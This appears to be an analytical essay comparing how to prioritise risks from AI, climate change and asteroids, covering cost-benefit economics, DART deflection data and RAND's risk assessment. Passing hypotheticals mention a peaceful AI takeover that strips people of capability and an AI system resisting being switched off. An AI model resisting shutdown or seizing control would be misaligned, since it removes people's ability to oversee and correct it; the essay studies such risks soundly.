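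If all three risks have fat tails and aversion to ruin is unlimited, each has an infinite expected loss, and the theorem cannot rank them. If aversion is limited, the ranking depends on the probabilities. With η at 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability *q* of the end of all life is

λ*q* ÷ (1 + λ*q*)

If λ is 1,000 and Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe are used for *q*, the share is about 99 per cent for AI, 50 per cent for climate change and 0.1 per cent for asteroids. Anyone who accepts Ord's figures and applies Weitzman's own method would rank AI first. The three shares add up to more than everything people have, so people could not pay all of them. Martin and Pindyck similarly conclude that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would be worth its cost.

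The theorem remains a good argument against ignoring extreme warming, but the same reasoning applies to AI. If a policymaker thinks a fat tail and a thin tail are equally likely to be correct, Weitzman recommends leaning towards the policy for the fat tail, because wrongly assuming a thin tail would be much worse than wrongly assuming a fat one. He compares this to buying fire insurance when two equally credible advisers disagree about whether a house needs it.

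### *Climate Endgame*

Weitzman gave reasons to worry about the tail but said little about how a hotter world would cause societies to collapse. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask in *Climate Endgame* whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or eventually to human extinction. They call the question "dangerously underexplored" and think there are ample reasons to suspect that a global catastrophe is possible.

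The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" gives four main reasons for concern. Climate change contributed to the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies, and to all five great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could also strain many parts of society at once, so that failures in food supplies, water supplies and the economy make one another worse. And it could leave humanity less able to recover from a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

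Food is the clearest example of the third route. The world's most productive farming regions could all have disastrous harvests at once, which the researchers call "breadbasket failures". Countries that normally import food in a bad year would find little for sale. The Leibniz Association's *Considering catastrophe*, a press release on the paper, adds that hotter and more extreme weather could create conditions for new disease outbreaks as people and wildlife move. It also lists tipping points that need more study, including methane from thawing permafrost, the loss of forests that absorb carbon and the disappearance of clouds.

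These mechanisms are plausible, but *Climate Endgame* is a proposal for research and does not estimate how likely any of them is to lead to collapse. The historical cases are also hard to apply to modern societies, because earlier societies had far less technology and trade. This made them more vulnerable to local droughts, but it also kept their failures from spreading.

Luke Kemp and colleagues support their claim of neglect with a text-mining study that found IPCC reports mention warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify. In the University of Cambridge's press release, *Climate change* (2022), Kemp calls ignoring the worst cases "naive risk-management at best".

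Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied the same year in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study, but argued that climate researchers already give extreme scenarios a great deal of attention. Many studies use a scenario with very high emissions that now looks implausible, and their results can make disaster seem more likely than it is.

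Both sides can be right, because a study of wheat yields under very high emissions is research on an extreme scenario but does not examine whether governments would survive several failed harvests in a row. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie have a strong case about emissions, but their case is weaker if they mean that extreme warming needs no more attention. Moderate emissions could still cause severe warming if climate sensitivity turned out to be high or thawing ground released large amounts of carbon. Neither argument shows that climate change is a greater risk than AI, since the lack of research on the worst outcomes leaves their probability uncertain, and that probability could be very low.

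### Present harm and the condition for other risks

Another argument for putting climate change first is that it is already doing harm. People can justify preventing more of that harm without relying on unlikely, extreme outcomes or on a forecast of an unprecedented technology.

Much of the damage will also be very hard to reverse. Weitzman cites calculations that if carbon dioxide reached 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped forever, the concentration would still be about 650 ppm after a century and about 500 ppm after a thousand years. Society therefore cannot wait to find out whether it is heading for the bad end of the distribution and then reverse the change.

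Émile Torres, writing in 2016 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives another reason to act on climate change first. Torres calls climate change and biodiversity loss "context risks" because they determine the conditions in which people will face every other danger. Neither is likely to kill everyone directly, but droughts, failed harvests and rising seas make wars and terrorism more likely. Torres cites a study that identified climate change as one cause of the Syrian drought of 2007–2010, which drove farmers into the cities before the civil war began in 2011.

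Torres extends the argument to AI and asteroid impact. Making a superintelligent system safe would be hard even in a peaceful and prosperous world. In a world of war and unrest, researchers would have less money and fewer chances to work together, and rival states would be more likely to race one another. A society preoccupied with its own survival would also find it harder to build and launch a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid. Torres accepts that AI may be the greater danger in the long term, but concludes that climate change and biodiversity loss should take priority for now.

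The argument depends on the size of this effect, which Torres does not estimate. Suppose that the risk from AI is 10 per cent and that severe climate change would raise it to 11 per cent. The extra percentage point would be ten times Ord's estimate for climate change, so Torres would have found an important effect that Ord's ranking by direct cause can hide. But the other 10 points would remain even if the climate were stable. To show that climate policy should come first, Torres would need evidence that it reduces the risk from AI more cheaply than working on AI does.

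Bill Gates, who has given billions of dollars to global health and invested heavily in clean energy, challenged the priority given to climate change in an October 2025 memo, written before that year's UN climate conference. He described climate change as a serious problem that will hurt the poorest people most but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He wanted governments to judge their efforts by how much they improve people's lives, rather than mainly by their effect on temperature. He argued that health and prosperity are poor countries' best protection against a changing climate, citing research from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab in which expected economic growth in low-income countries cut projected deaths from climate change by more than half.

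Some climate scientists objected that Gates had treated connected problems as separate. Michael Mann, of the University of Pennsylvania, replied that there is no greater threat to developing countries than the climate crisis. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher at the University of Washington and one of Kemp's co-authors, agreed that the UN talks should focus on health and well-being. But she thought Gates was wrong to assume that the rest of the world would stay the same while clean technology spread.

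Gates's argument is strongest against the claim that climate change should come first because of the harm it does now. If the aim is to save poor people's lives soon, vaccines and malaria control may do more than climate policy. His confidence that humanity will survive is consistent with Ord's low estimate, but it does not address the concerns of Weitzman and Kemp about outcomes well outside the range that Gates considers likely. The growth he relies on could also slow or stop in a much hotter world, leaving the poorest countries without the protection he expects it to give them.

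## The case for judging each risk by its own costs and benefits

Nobody has to choose between AI and climate change if there is enough money for every worthwhile measure against both. A government can assess each proposal separately and fund it if the harm it would prevent outweighs its cost. A small risk can then deserve money even when much larger ones exist, because it may be cheap to remove. Economists already use this method for ordinary disasters. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) summarises a 2016 review by Reinhard Mechler, which found that the benefits of measures against such disasters were typically about four times the cost.

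Wagner and Weitzman conceded that society would have to choose among catastrophe policies if those policies used up all its resources, but they thought society was nowhere near that point.

### Posner's rule

Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, applied this approach to asteroids, global warming and superintelligent machines in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, published in *Resources*, gives his rule of thumb that spending on prevention should equal the expected loss. Posner wanted to show that the United States, which spent about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids, was doing too little.

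The rule gives the most that society should pay to remove a risk entirely, so a programme that removes half of the risk is worth at most half as much.

The spending ceiling also depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Posner used a deliberately low figure of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction, or a little under $100,000 for each person then alive. If an extinction-level impact has a 1 in 100 million chance each year, the rule justifies spending only $6 million a year, not much more than the United States was already spending. At $10 million a life, roughly what US agencies now use in safety regulations, the ceiling is about $640 million a year. Posner's complaint therefore holds only if lives are valued more highly or the estimate includes the extra deaths from smaller, more frequent impacts.

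He favoured a tax on emissions to address warming, partly because it would push companies to develop cleaner technology. The rule is harder to apply to superintelligent machines because there is no past record from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Matheny's calculation

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Jason Matheny (2007) used only a few inputs to calculate the cost of preventing extinction by asteroid.

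| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an extinction-level impact this century | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of that risk a detection and deflection programme removes | 50% |
| Fall in the chance of extinction | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Life-years lost in an extinction (10 billion people × 1.6 million years) | 16,000 trillion |
| Expected life-years saved | 8 billion |
| Cost of the programme | $20 billion |
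| Cost per life-year saved | $2.50 |

Few health programmes are as cheap as that. The cost and the impact probability are fairly solid, but the 50 per cent is an assumption. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 estimate of $250 million a year for finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide and testing a deflection. Over a century that would come to $25 billion, close to Matheny's total.

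Nearly all of the benefit comes from the 1.6 million years, which Matheny counts without discounting later years. If only people alive today count, and each has 40 years left, the same programme saves an expected 5,000 lives, or 200,000 life-years, at $100,000 per life-year. That is 40,000 times Matheny's figure, though still within what rich countries pay to save a year of life.

Calculating expected deaths from impacts of all sizes gives a similar answer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection*, a 2010 report by the US National Research Council put the remaining risk at 91 deaths a year on average. If spending $250 million a year halved that, each life saved would cost about $5.5 million. The spending would be worthwhile at the US value of $10 million a life, but not at the lower values that poorer countries use.

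*How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (RealClearScience, 2020) quotes Matheny making a much stronger claim about present people, that ordinary values of life would warrant spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. At $10 million a life, that spending would have to prevent 1,600 to 3,200 expected deaths a year, many times the 2010 estimate, so his figure looks at least ten times too high.

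The same article reports a much higher ceiling, calculated by the journalist Bryan Walsh. He values every present and future life at $50,000 and gets $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world economy. His figures imply a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction each year. With Matheny's probability the ceiling falls to $1.5 trillion, which is still far more than any government would consider. The case for asteroid detection is most convincing when it leaves out future generations, because the programme's benefits exceed its costs even without them.

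### Testing deflection: DART and Hera

When Matheny assumed that a programme could remove half of the risk, nobody had moved an asteroid. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) did so on 26 September 2022 by hitting Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is 151 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Astronomers chose a pair because they could time the orbit from Earth by watching for dips in brightness when one body passes into the other's shadow.

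Before the DART spacecraft hit it, Dimorphos took 11.92 hours to complete an orbit. If the asteroid had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, that time would have fallen by about 7 minutes. But an impact also throws out rock, and the recoil adds to the push. Some simulations that included this effect predicted a change of more than 40 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023) measured a change of 33 minutes, with an uncertainty of one minute, in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*. Later observations cited in *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) refined this to 33.24 minutes. The mission's leaders had aimed for a change of just 73 seconds, according to Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit around the sun*.

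The European Space Agency (ESA) describes the change as much greater than predicted, but it was within the range of predictions that Thomas and colleagues give. The highest predictions were about six times the lowest, which is a lot of uncertainty for anyone planning to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023) calculated in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* that the DART spacecraft's crash slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres a second. They express the effect of recoil from the ejected debris as β (beta), the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. Without recoil, β would be 1. They estimate that it is between 2.2 and 4.9. The range is wide because nobody knows the mass of Dimorphos, and a heavier asteroid would have needed more momentum to slow by the same amount.

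ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in late 2026. Its first images, described in IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), show that the crash flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. The other sides look much the same as before. Dimorphos is now tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across orbit the pair. Hera still has to measure the mass, which will narrow the range for β, and in January 2027 it is due to release two small satellites, one with a radar to probe the asteroid's interior. ESA's *First light* lists the structure and composition of Dimorphos among the main unknowns, since they help determine how much recoil an impact produces.

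The two missions cost far less than Matheny's $20 billion. Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’* puts DART at $330 million and Hera at €360 million. But they tested deflection on a far smaller object than the ones in his calculation.

A change in an asteroid's speed moves it along its orbit by roughly three times the change multiplied by the time that passes. A change of 2.7 millimetres a second shifts it by about 2,600 kilometres in ten years and by 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth, in about 25 years. An asteroid one kilometre wide has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same crash would slow it by only about 0.01 millimetres a second. Science News' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed an asteroid’s orbit around the sun* reports a similar result for Dimorphos and Didymos together. Didymos is about 730 metres wide,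 and the DART crash slowed the pair in its path around the Sun by just over 0.01 millimetres a second. That change would shift the pair by less than 25 kilometres in 25 years.

DART is therefore good evidence that a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid big enough to destroy a city or devastate a region, given decades of warning. To deflect an object that could end civilisation, a government would need hundreds of similar impacts, a much heavier spacecraft, or nuclear explosives, which nobody has tested on an asteroid. Nobody has tried to deflect an asteroid at short notice, or one made of solid metal.

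### Paying to protect people alive today

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the method to much larger risks in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025). They count only people alive today, and they value lives as US agencies do, by what people will pay for small improvements in safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

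Shulman and Thornley propose measures against the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They project that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of about 330 million, that would prevent 330,000 expected deaths, at roughly $1.2 million each. At a value of $10 million per life, the benefit is $3.3 trillion, about eight times the cost.

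The cost is much easier to defend than the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement about measures that governments have mostly not tried. The reduction estimate has some room for error, because the package would break even at 0.012 points. But a good score for the whole package could hide an AI component that did nothing, so a strict version of the method would have to test each measure separately.

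Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations for a political reason. They think the longtermist argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose. In their view, policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as longtermist ones, and voters could accept them.

### Economic models of AI risk

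An asteroid programme only has to be worth its cost, but a decision about AI also has to take account of what people would lose without it. The economist Charles Jones includes this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to continue using AI, and can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

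Suppose that a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and puts 1 per cent of *v* at risk, so it is worthwhile as long as

0.10 > 0.01 × *v*

or, put more simply, as long as *v* is below 10. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as ever. How fast it rises depends on η, the aversion to risk that also appears in Weitzman's theorem.

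| Aversion to risk (η) | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

With η at 1, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. With η at 2, a value many economists consider reasonable, it stops using AI within five years. But Jones finds that people would accept much more risk, even with a high η, if AI also cured diseases and greatly lengthened lives, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

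The model assumes that stopping is easy, but it may not be when several companies and countries are competing. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the technology as given and estimates how much spending on safety is justified. He starts with a rough comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 per cent of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think that AI poses at least as great a risk over the next decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of US national income per head. Jones then models how well safety spending works and concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year, now about $300 billion in the United States, can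 be justified without placing any value on future generations.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. They compare scenarios ranging from human extinction to unprecedented abundance, and calculate what a typical person would give up to avoid the bad ones. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some scenarios the person would prefer that nobody develop AI. They contrast the spending they consider justified with the about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, as *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* notes.

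All these models are better at estimating the value of safety than at estimating how much safety a given budget would buy. If research cannot make AI safer, the right research budget is zero, however high the probability of extinction. Jones has to assume a relationship between spending and risk, and he has no equivalent of DART to base it on. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* has the same problem on a larger scale. It estimates the value of halving all human-made catastrophic risks over the next century, and takes the 50 per cent figure from Matheny's work on asteroids. Engineers can at least design and cost a programme to halve the asteroid risk, but no comparable programme exists for AI.

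### The price of a tonne of carbon

Climate economists apply the method using a single number, the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, they run a model of the economy and climate with and without the extra tonne, then add up the difference in damage over the following centuries, giving later damage less weight. A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the social cost of carbon for each tonne of emissions it prevents.

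In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190, using a discount rate of 2 per cent. The estimate was $120 with a rate of 2.5 per cent and $340 with 1.5 per cent. The US government's previous estimate, which used a 3 per cent rate and older models of damage, was $51. A project that cuts emissions at $100 a tonne costs more than the benefit if the damage is valued at $51, but less if it is valued at $190. In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to avoid using such estimates unless a law required it.

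Cost-benefit analysis suits climate change better than it suits AI. Engineers know roughly how much carbon a wind farm or a heat pump saves, so most of the uncertainty is about the benefits of cutting emissions. But estimates of those benefits leave out many of the extreme outcomes that worried Weitzman, including most tipping points and the wars or political collapse that could follow severe warming.

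### Why good projects can be too many together

Funding every project that passes a cost-benefit test also has a flaw that better estimates would not fix, which Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck identified in their 2015 paper *Averting Catastrophes*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a project is small compared with the economy. Projects to avert major catastrophes are too large for that assumption, so whether one is worthwhile can depend on which other catastrophes society averts.

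In the basic version of their model, each catastrophe would permanently reduce everyone's consumption. People would give up a share *w* of their consumption for ever to avert one of them. To find what they would give up to avert several together, one adds the benefits on a scale that reflects their aversion to risk. With η = 2 the formula is

1 ÷ (1 − *w* for all) − 1 = the sum of [1 ÷ (1 − *w* for each) − 1]

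Suppose people would give up 30 per cent of their consumption to avert any one of three catastrophes alone, and averting each one costs 25 per cent of whatever consumption remains. Each project passes a cost-benefit test when an analyst looks at it separately, but the costs and benefits are different when the analyst looks at all three together.

| Invented example | Most people would pay | Actual cost | Net effect, as a change in consumption |
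|---|---|---|---|
| Avert one | 30% | 25% | +7.1% |
| Avert two | 46% | 44% | +4.5% |
| Avert all three | 56% | 58% | −3.6% |

The best choice is to avert one of the three risks and live with the other two. Averting all three leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Paying to avert one risk makes people poorer, so paying to avert the next hurts more. Removing one threat also means people can expect to be richer in future, which makes the losses from another threat somewhat easier to bear.

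The original claim that no ranking is needed is therefore wrong for projects on this scale. Society has to compare combinations of projects, and three catastrophes give eight combinations, including doing nothing. The amounts in the example are extreme but not absurd. In Jones's calculation for AI, the value of a statistical life implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth more than a year's income. The measure has limits for large risks, however, because economists derive it from the small risks that people face at work or on the road, and nobody can pay more than everything they have.

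The objection is much weaker for small projects. In the example, after society has averted one large catastrophe, a further small project is worth funding if its benefit, judged alone, is at least 1.4 times its cost. An asteroid programme that costs $250 million a year and halves an expected 91 deaths passes this test. At $10 million a life, its benefit is 1.8 times its cost, even without counting the future generations that an extinction would prevent.

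## The case against a single ranking

Anyone who ranks the three hazards by expected loss, or weighs each project against its cost, needs a probability for each hazard. The US Congress asked for such estimates in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. RAND researchers then assessed all three hazards, along with nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but decided not to compare them by probability.

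The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and other officials, including those from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the armed forces, to send Congress a report within a year of the Act and another every ten years. Each report must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must do the same for individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition the law doesn't attach to the total. Willis and colleagues, who did the RAND study for the department, conclude that the total risk has been growing and will probably keep growing, but they put no number on it.

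### Why RAND did not compare probabilities

One reason not to use a single ranking is that the evidence is thin. AI is new, and scientists poorly understand the processes that would cause extreme climate change. Analysts often fill such gaps with structured elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. Willis and colleagues expect this method to be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks, and they would have low confidence in a probability for them from any source.

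The three hazards also arise from very different processes, so the kinds of evidence about them differ. Willis and colleagues think that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

Suppose two hazards are each estimated to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The first estimate comes from counting craters and tracking orbits, and another decade of observation will hardly change it. The second is the median answer of thirty experts, who might say 1 in 50 next year. A ranking by probability would place the two hazards level, but a government would have good reason to treat them differently, for example by paying for research on the second before building defences against it.

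Willis and colleagues also warn against confusing low confidence with low probability. Low confidence means the best current understanding could easily change, in either direction. Their poor opinion of the evidence on AI is therefore no reason to think an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

### Four kinds of consequence

Every hazard gets the same set of questions instead of a single probability: how it could lead to catastrophe, what the consequences would be, when it might happen, whether the risk will change in the next decade, and what people could do about it. Answering these questions separately shows which steps of a disaster are well understood. Scientists can confidently predict an asteroid's orbit and the immediate effects of its impact, but they know little about how governments and economies would respond to the worst impacts. A single probability of catastrophe would combine the well-understood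 steps with the poorly understood ones.

The RAND study sorts consequences into four categories:

- Mortality is the number of deaths within a few years, to the nearest order of magnitude, from millions or fewer up to billions.
- Ecosystem instability ranges from minor damage to the destruction of an ecosystem.
- Societal instability covers economic losses and failures of government.
- Reduced human capability, an idea taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, covers losses of bodily health, of ties to other people and of control over one's surroundings.

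For the last three, the assessment also considers how far the damage would spread and how long it would last.

Willis and colleagues count more than deaths because an event could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. A peaceful AI takeover could cause no deaths but an almost total loss of human capability, and a ranking by expected deaths would put it last. But combining the four categories into one score requires deciding how many deaths are as bad as the loss of self-government, and no measurement can settle that. Willis and colleagues keep the categories separate and admit that the fourth is the hardest to define.

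Their main findings for the three hazards are as follows.

| | Main consequences | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Trend over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Widespread destruction; possible extinction from large objects | 30 m wide: every 100 years or so; 300 m: every 100,000; 3,000 m: every 10 million | Geological record and observations of near-Earth objects | Constant or falling |
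| Climate change | Deaths and damaged ecosystems, then slower growth and reduced capability | 2°C likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Robust near-term temperature predictions, much less certainty about later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| AI | Makes other catastrophic risks worse; could destabilise society or disempower people | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling | Rising, but by an amount that is very hard to determine |

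The likelihood column has a different kind of entry for each risk. For asteroids it gives the frequency of impacts, and one every 10 million years is a 1 in 100,000 chance per century. For climate change it gives the chance of reaching a given temperature, with no date and no estimate of how often such warming would cause a global catastrophe. For AI it gives no number because the risk is "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the outcome would come about. Ranking the three entries therefore requires additional assumptions.

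Willis and colleagues still make some judgements of likelihood. They call the chance of an AI takeover within a century unknowable, but say there is no compelling evidence that one could happen in the next 30 years. Many readers will take that to mean the chance is low, despite the warning about low confidence.

The AI assessment is also the one most in need of an update. Willis and colleagues wrote it before developers released the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They counted a 2023 executive order, which made developers share safety test results with the government, as a step towards managing the risk, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the Act, the second report to Congress is not due until about 2033. Ten years is far too long between assessments of AI, although the evidence on asteroids changes little in that time.

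### Matching the response to the evidence

Willis and colleagues sort the hazards on a chart by how far the consequences would spread, from a region to the whole world, and by how good the evidence is. The chart splits each of the three hazards into parts. Asteroids are divided into small, medium-sized and large. Climate change is divided into worse storms, floods and other natural hazards, and the crossing of global climate thresholds. AI is divided into its influence on existing risks and misaligned artificial general intelligence.

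The split affects any ranking, since a city hit by a small asteroid has more in common with a city hit by a hurricane than with a world hit by a large asteroid. Rankings also differ in which part of a hazard they include. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers asteroids, climate change and AI, but its discussion of AI is about military decision-making, while Ord's 1 in 10 estimate is for misaligned AI. The two works could therefore rate the importance of "AI" very differently without contradicting each other.

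Willis and colleagues think governments can start with their existing planning systems where the damage would be regional and the evidence is good. Governments can prepare for stronger hurricanes, improve NASA's asteroid defences and practise evacuations, which would also help after a volcanic eruption or a limited nuclear attack. The other hazards need responses that do not yet exist, and institutions able to carry them out across borders. Willis and colleagues list no options for recovery from an AI catastrophe because they think one could happen in too many undefined ways.

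When nobody can agree on the probability of a risk, one recommendation is to choose robust strategies, which do reasonably well in many possible futures. An invented example shows the difference between a robust strategy and one that relies on a forecast. A government has a fixed sum to spend on AI safety, climate policy or both, and does not know whether the risk from AI is high or low.

| Invented example | Benefit if AI risk is high | Benefit if AI risk is low | Worst result, as a share of the best available |
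|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on AI | 100 | 5 | 25% |
| Spend everything on climate | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Split the money | 70 | 16 | 70% |

Splitting the money is never the best choice in hindsight, but it always achieves at least 70 per cent of the best choice's benefit. A government that knew the chance of a high AI risk could do better. Spending everything on AI would have the highest expected benefit if that chance were above about 27 per cent, and spending everything on climate would if it were below about 7 per cent. When advisers' estimates range from 5 to 50 per cent, splitting the money avoids the large loss from spending everything on the wrong risk.

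The example still measures the benefits of AI safety and climate policy in the same unit. Robust planning does not require agreed probabilities, but the planner needs some view of how bad each kind of harm is. RAND also declined to put the severity of those harms on one scale.

### What the Act requires next

The next step under the Act does not require ranking the risks. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions are the same whether the cause was an asteroid, a run of failed harvests or an AI-assisted attack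 on the power grid.

An annex of this kind prepares for the aftermath of a catastrophe but does nothing to prevent one. The law also sets no deadline for adding the annex. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so neither step has a fixed deadline. The law gives the Secretary no new powers beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

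### Comparing actions instead of hazards

GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has a different objection to ranking hazards. It has no quarrel with numbers, but thinks that analysts should use them to compare actions. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett proposed this approach in 2017 under the name "integrated assessment", which puts all global catastrophic risks into one analysis and looks for the best ways to reduce the total. In its simplest form, the calculation is

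value of an action = fall in expected loss from asteroids + fall from climate change + fall from AI + … (and so on for every other risk)

A term is negative if the action makes that risk worse. GCRI's example is nuclear power, which can reduce global warming but also make nuclear war more likely.

Asteroid defence involves a similar trade-off, which Baum analysed in a 2019 paper. Nuclear explosives may be the only way to deflect a very large asteroid, but a country that keeps them ready for that purpose could also use them in war. In Ord's estimates, nuclear war is 1,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe. A stock of explosives that halved the impact risk would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the risk from nuclear war by more than 0.05 per cent of its present level.

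Other actions look better in an integrated assessment than in a list of hazards. Food reserves could save lives after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or several bad harvests in a row. Willis and colleagues similarly say that resilient societies and capable governments help with many hazards, while the ability to deflect an asteroid helps with only one. A donor who picks the top hazard on a list and then looks for projects to fund may never consider such work.

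The disadvantage of integrated assessment is that it needs more estimates than a ranking. Ranking three hazards requires three expected losses, while assessing ten actions against those hazards requires thirty estimates of how much each action would change each risk, and most of the estimates for AI would be guesses. So although integrated assessment addresses the complaint that hazards are the wrong thing to compare, it makes RAND's problem with weak evidence worse.

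### Who should set the priorities

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp question who does the ranking. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that research on existential risk is full of value judgements, such as which futures count as a loss and how dangerous a remedy can acceptably be. A small group of researchers makes these judgements, and its members tend to share an outlook that most people do not hold. Cremer and Kemp do not think such a group should decide for everyone else. They want researchers to separate how a catastrophe could happen from how bad it would be, bring a wider range of people into the field, and make its policy recommendations more democratic.

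Their argument is strongest on questions of value. An astronomer knows more about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but has no special authority on whether human extinction is worse than the deaths of half of all people alive. The argument is weaker on questions of fact, since a vote cannot show how likely an AI system is to resist being switched off. Facts and values are hard to separate for AI, because a researcher's estimate of the risk may depend partly on which outcomes they count as disasters.

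A small survey suggests how a more public ranking might look. For *Existential Risks*, an undergraduate project at the University of York, Gaskell asked 150 people in June 2022 to rank the 11 risks on Ord's list separately by importance, tractability, neglectedness and how much the risks worried them. The average positions of the three hazards were as follows, where 1 is the highest and 11 the lowest.

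| | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Asteroids and comets | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Misaligned AI | 8.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Climate change came first of the 11 risks for both importance and worry. Asteroids came ninth and misaligned AI tenth, although the gap between those two was too small to mean much. Gaskell found almost no relation between this order and Ord's. Their Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.11. The orders for worry and importance had a tau of 0.86, so people worried most about the risks they considered most important.

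The answers on tractability and neglectedness are much less informative. If people had ranked the risks at random, each would have averaged 6, and for tractability all 11 averages were between 5.4 and 6.5. Gaskell reads this as a lack of consensus, but many participants may have had no opinion. Participants also ranked climate change as the most neglected risk, even though far more people work on it than on AI safety. They may have meant that governments are doing too little compared with what is needed. That was Wagner and Weitzman's third criterion, and it doesn't measure how much an extra dollar would add.

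Gaskell finds the gap between the public and the experts concerning, and suggests that people are unaware of the danger from misaligned AI. The survey is too weak to support this. Its "expert" ranking consists of one philosopher's estimates. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, while the participants ranked importance and worry, so a participant could have accepted all his probabilities and still worried more about the harm that warming is already doing. The participants' average age was also in the twenties, and three quarters of them lived in Europe. They answered five months before the release of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of how people would rank AI now.

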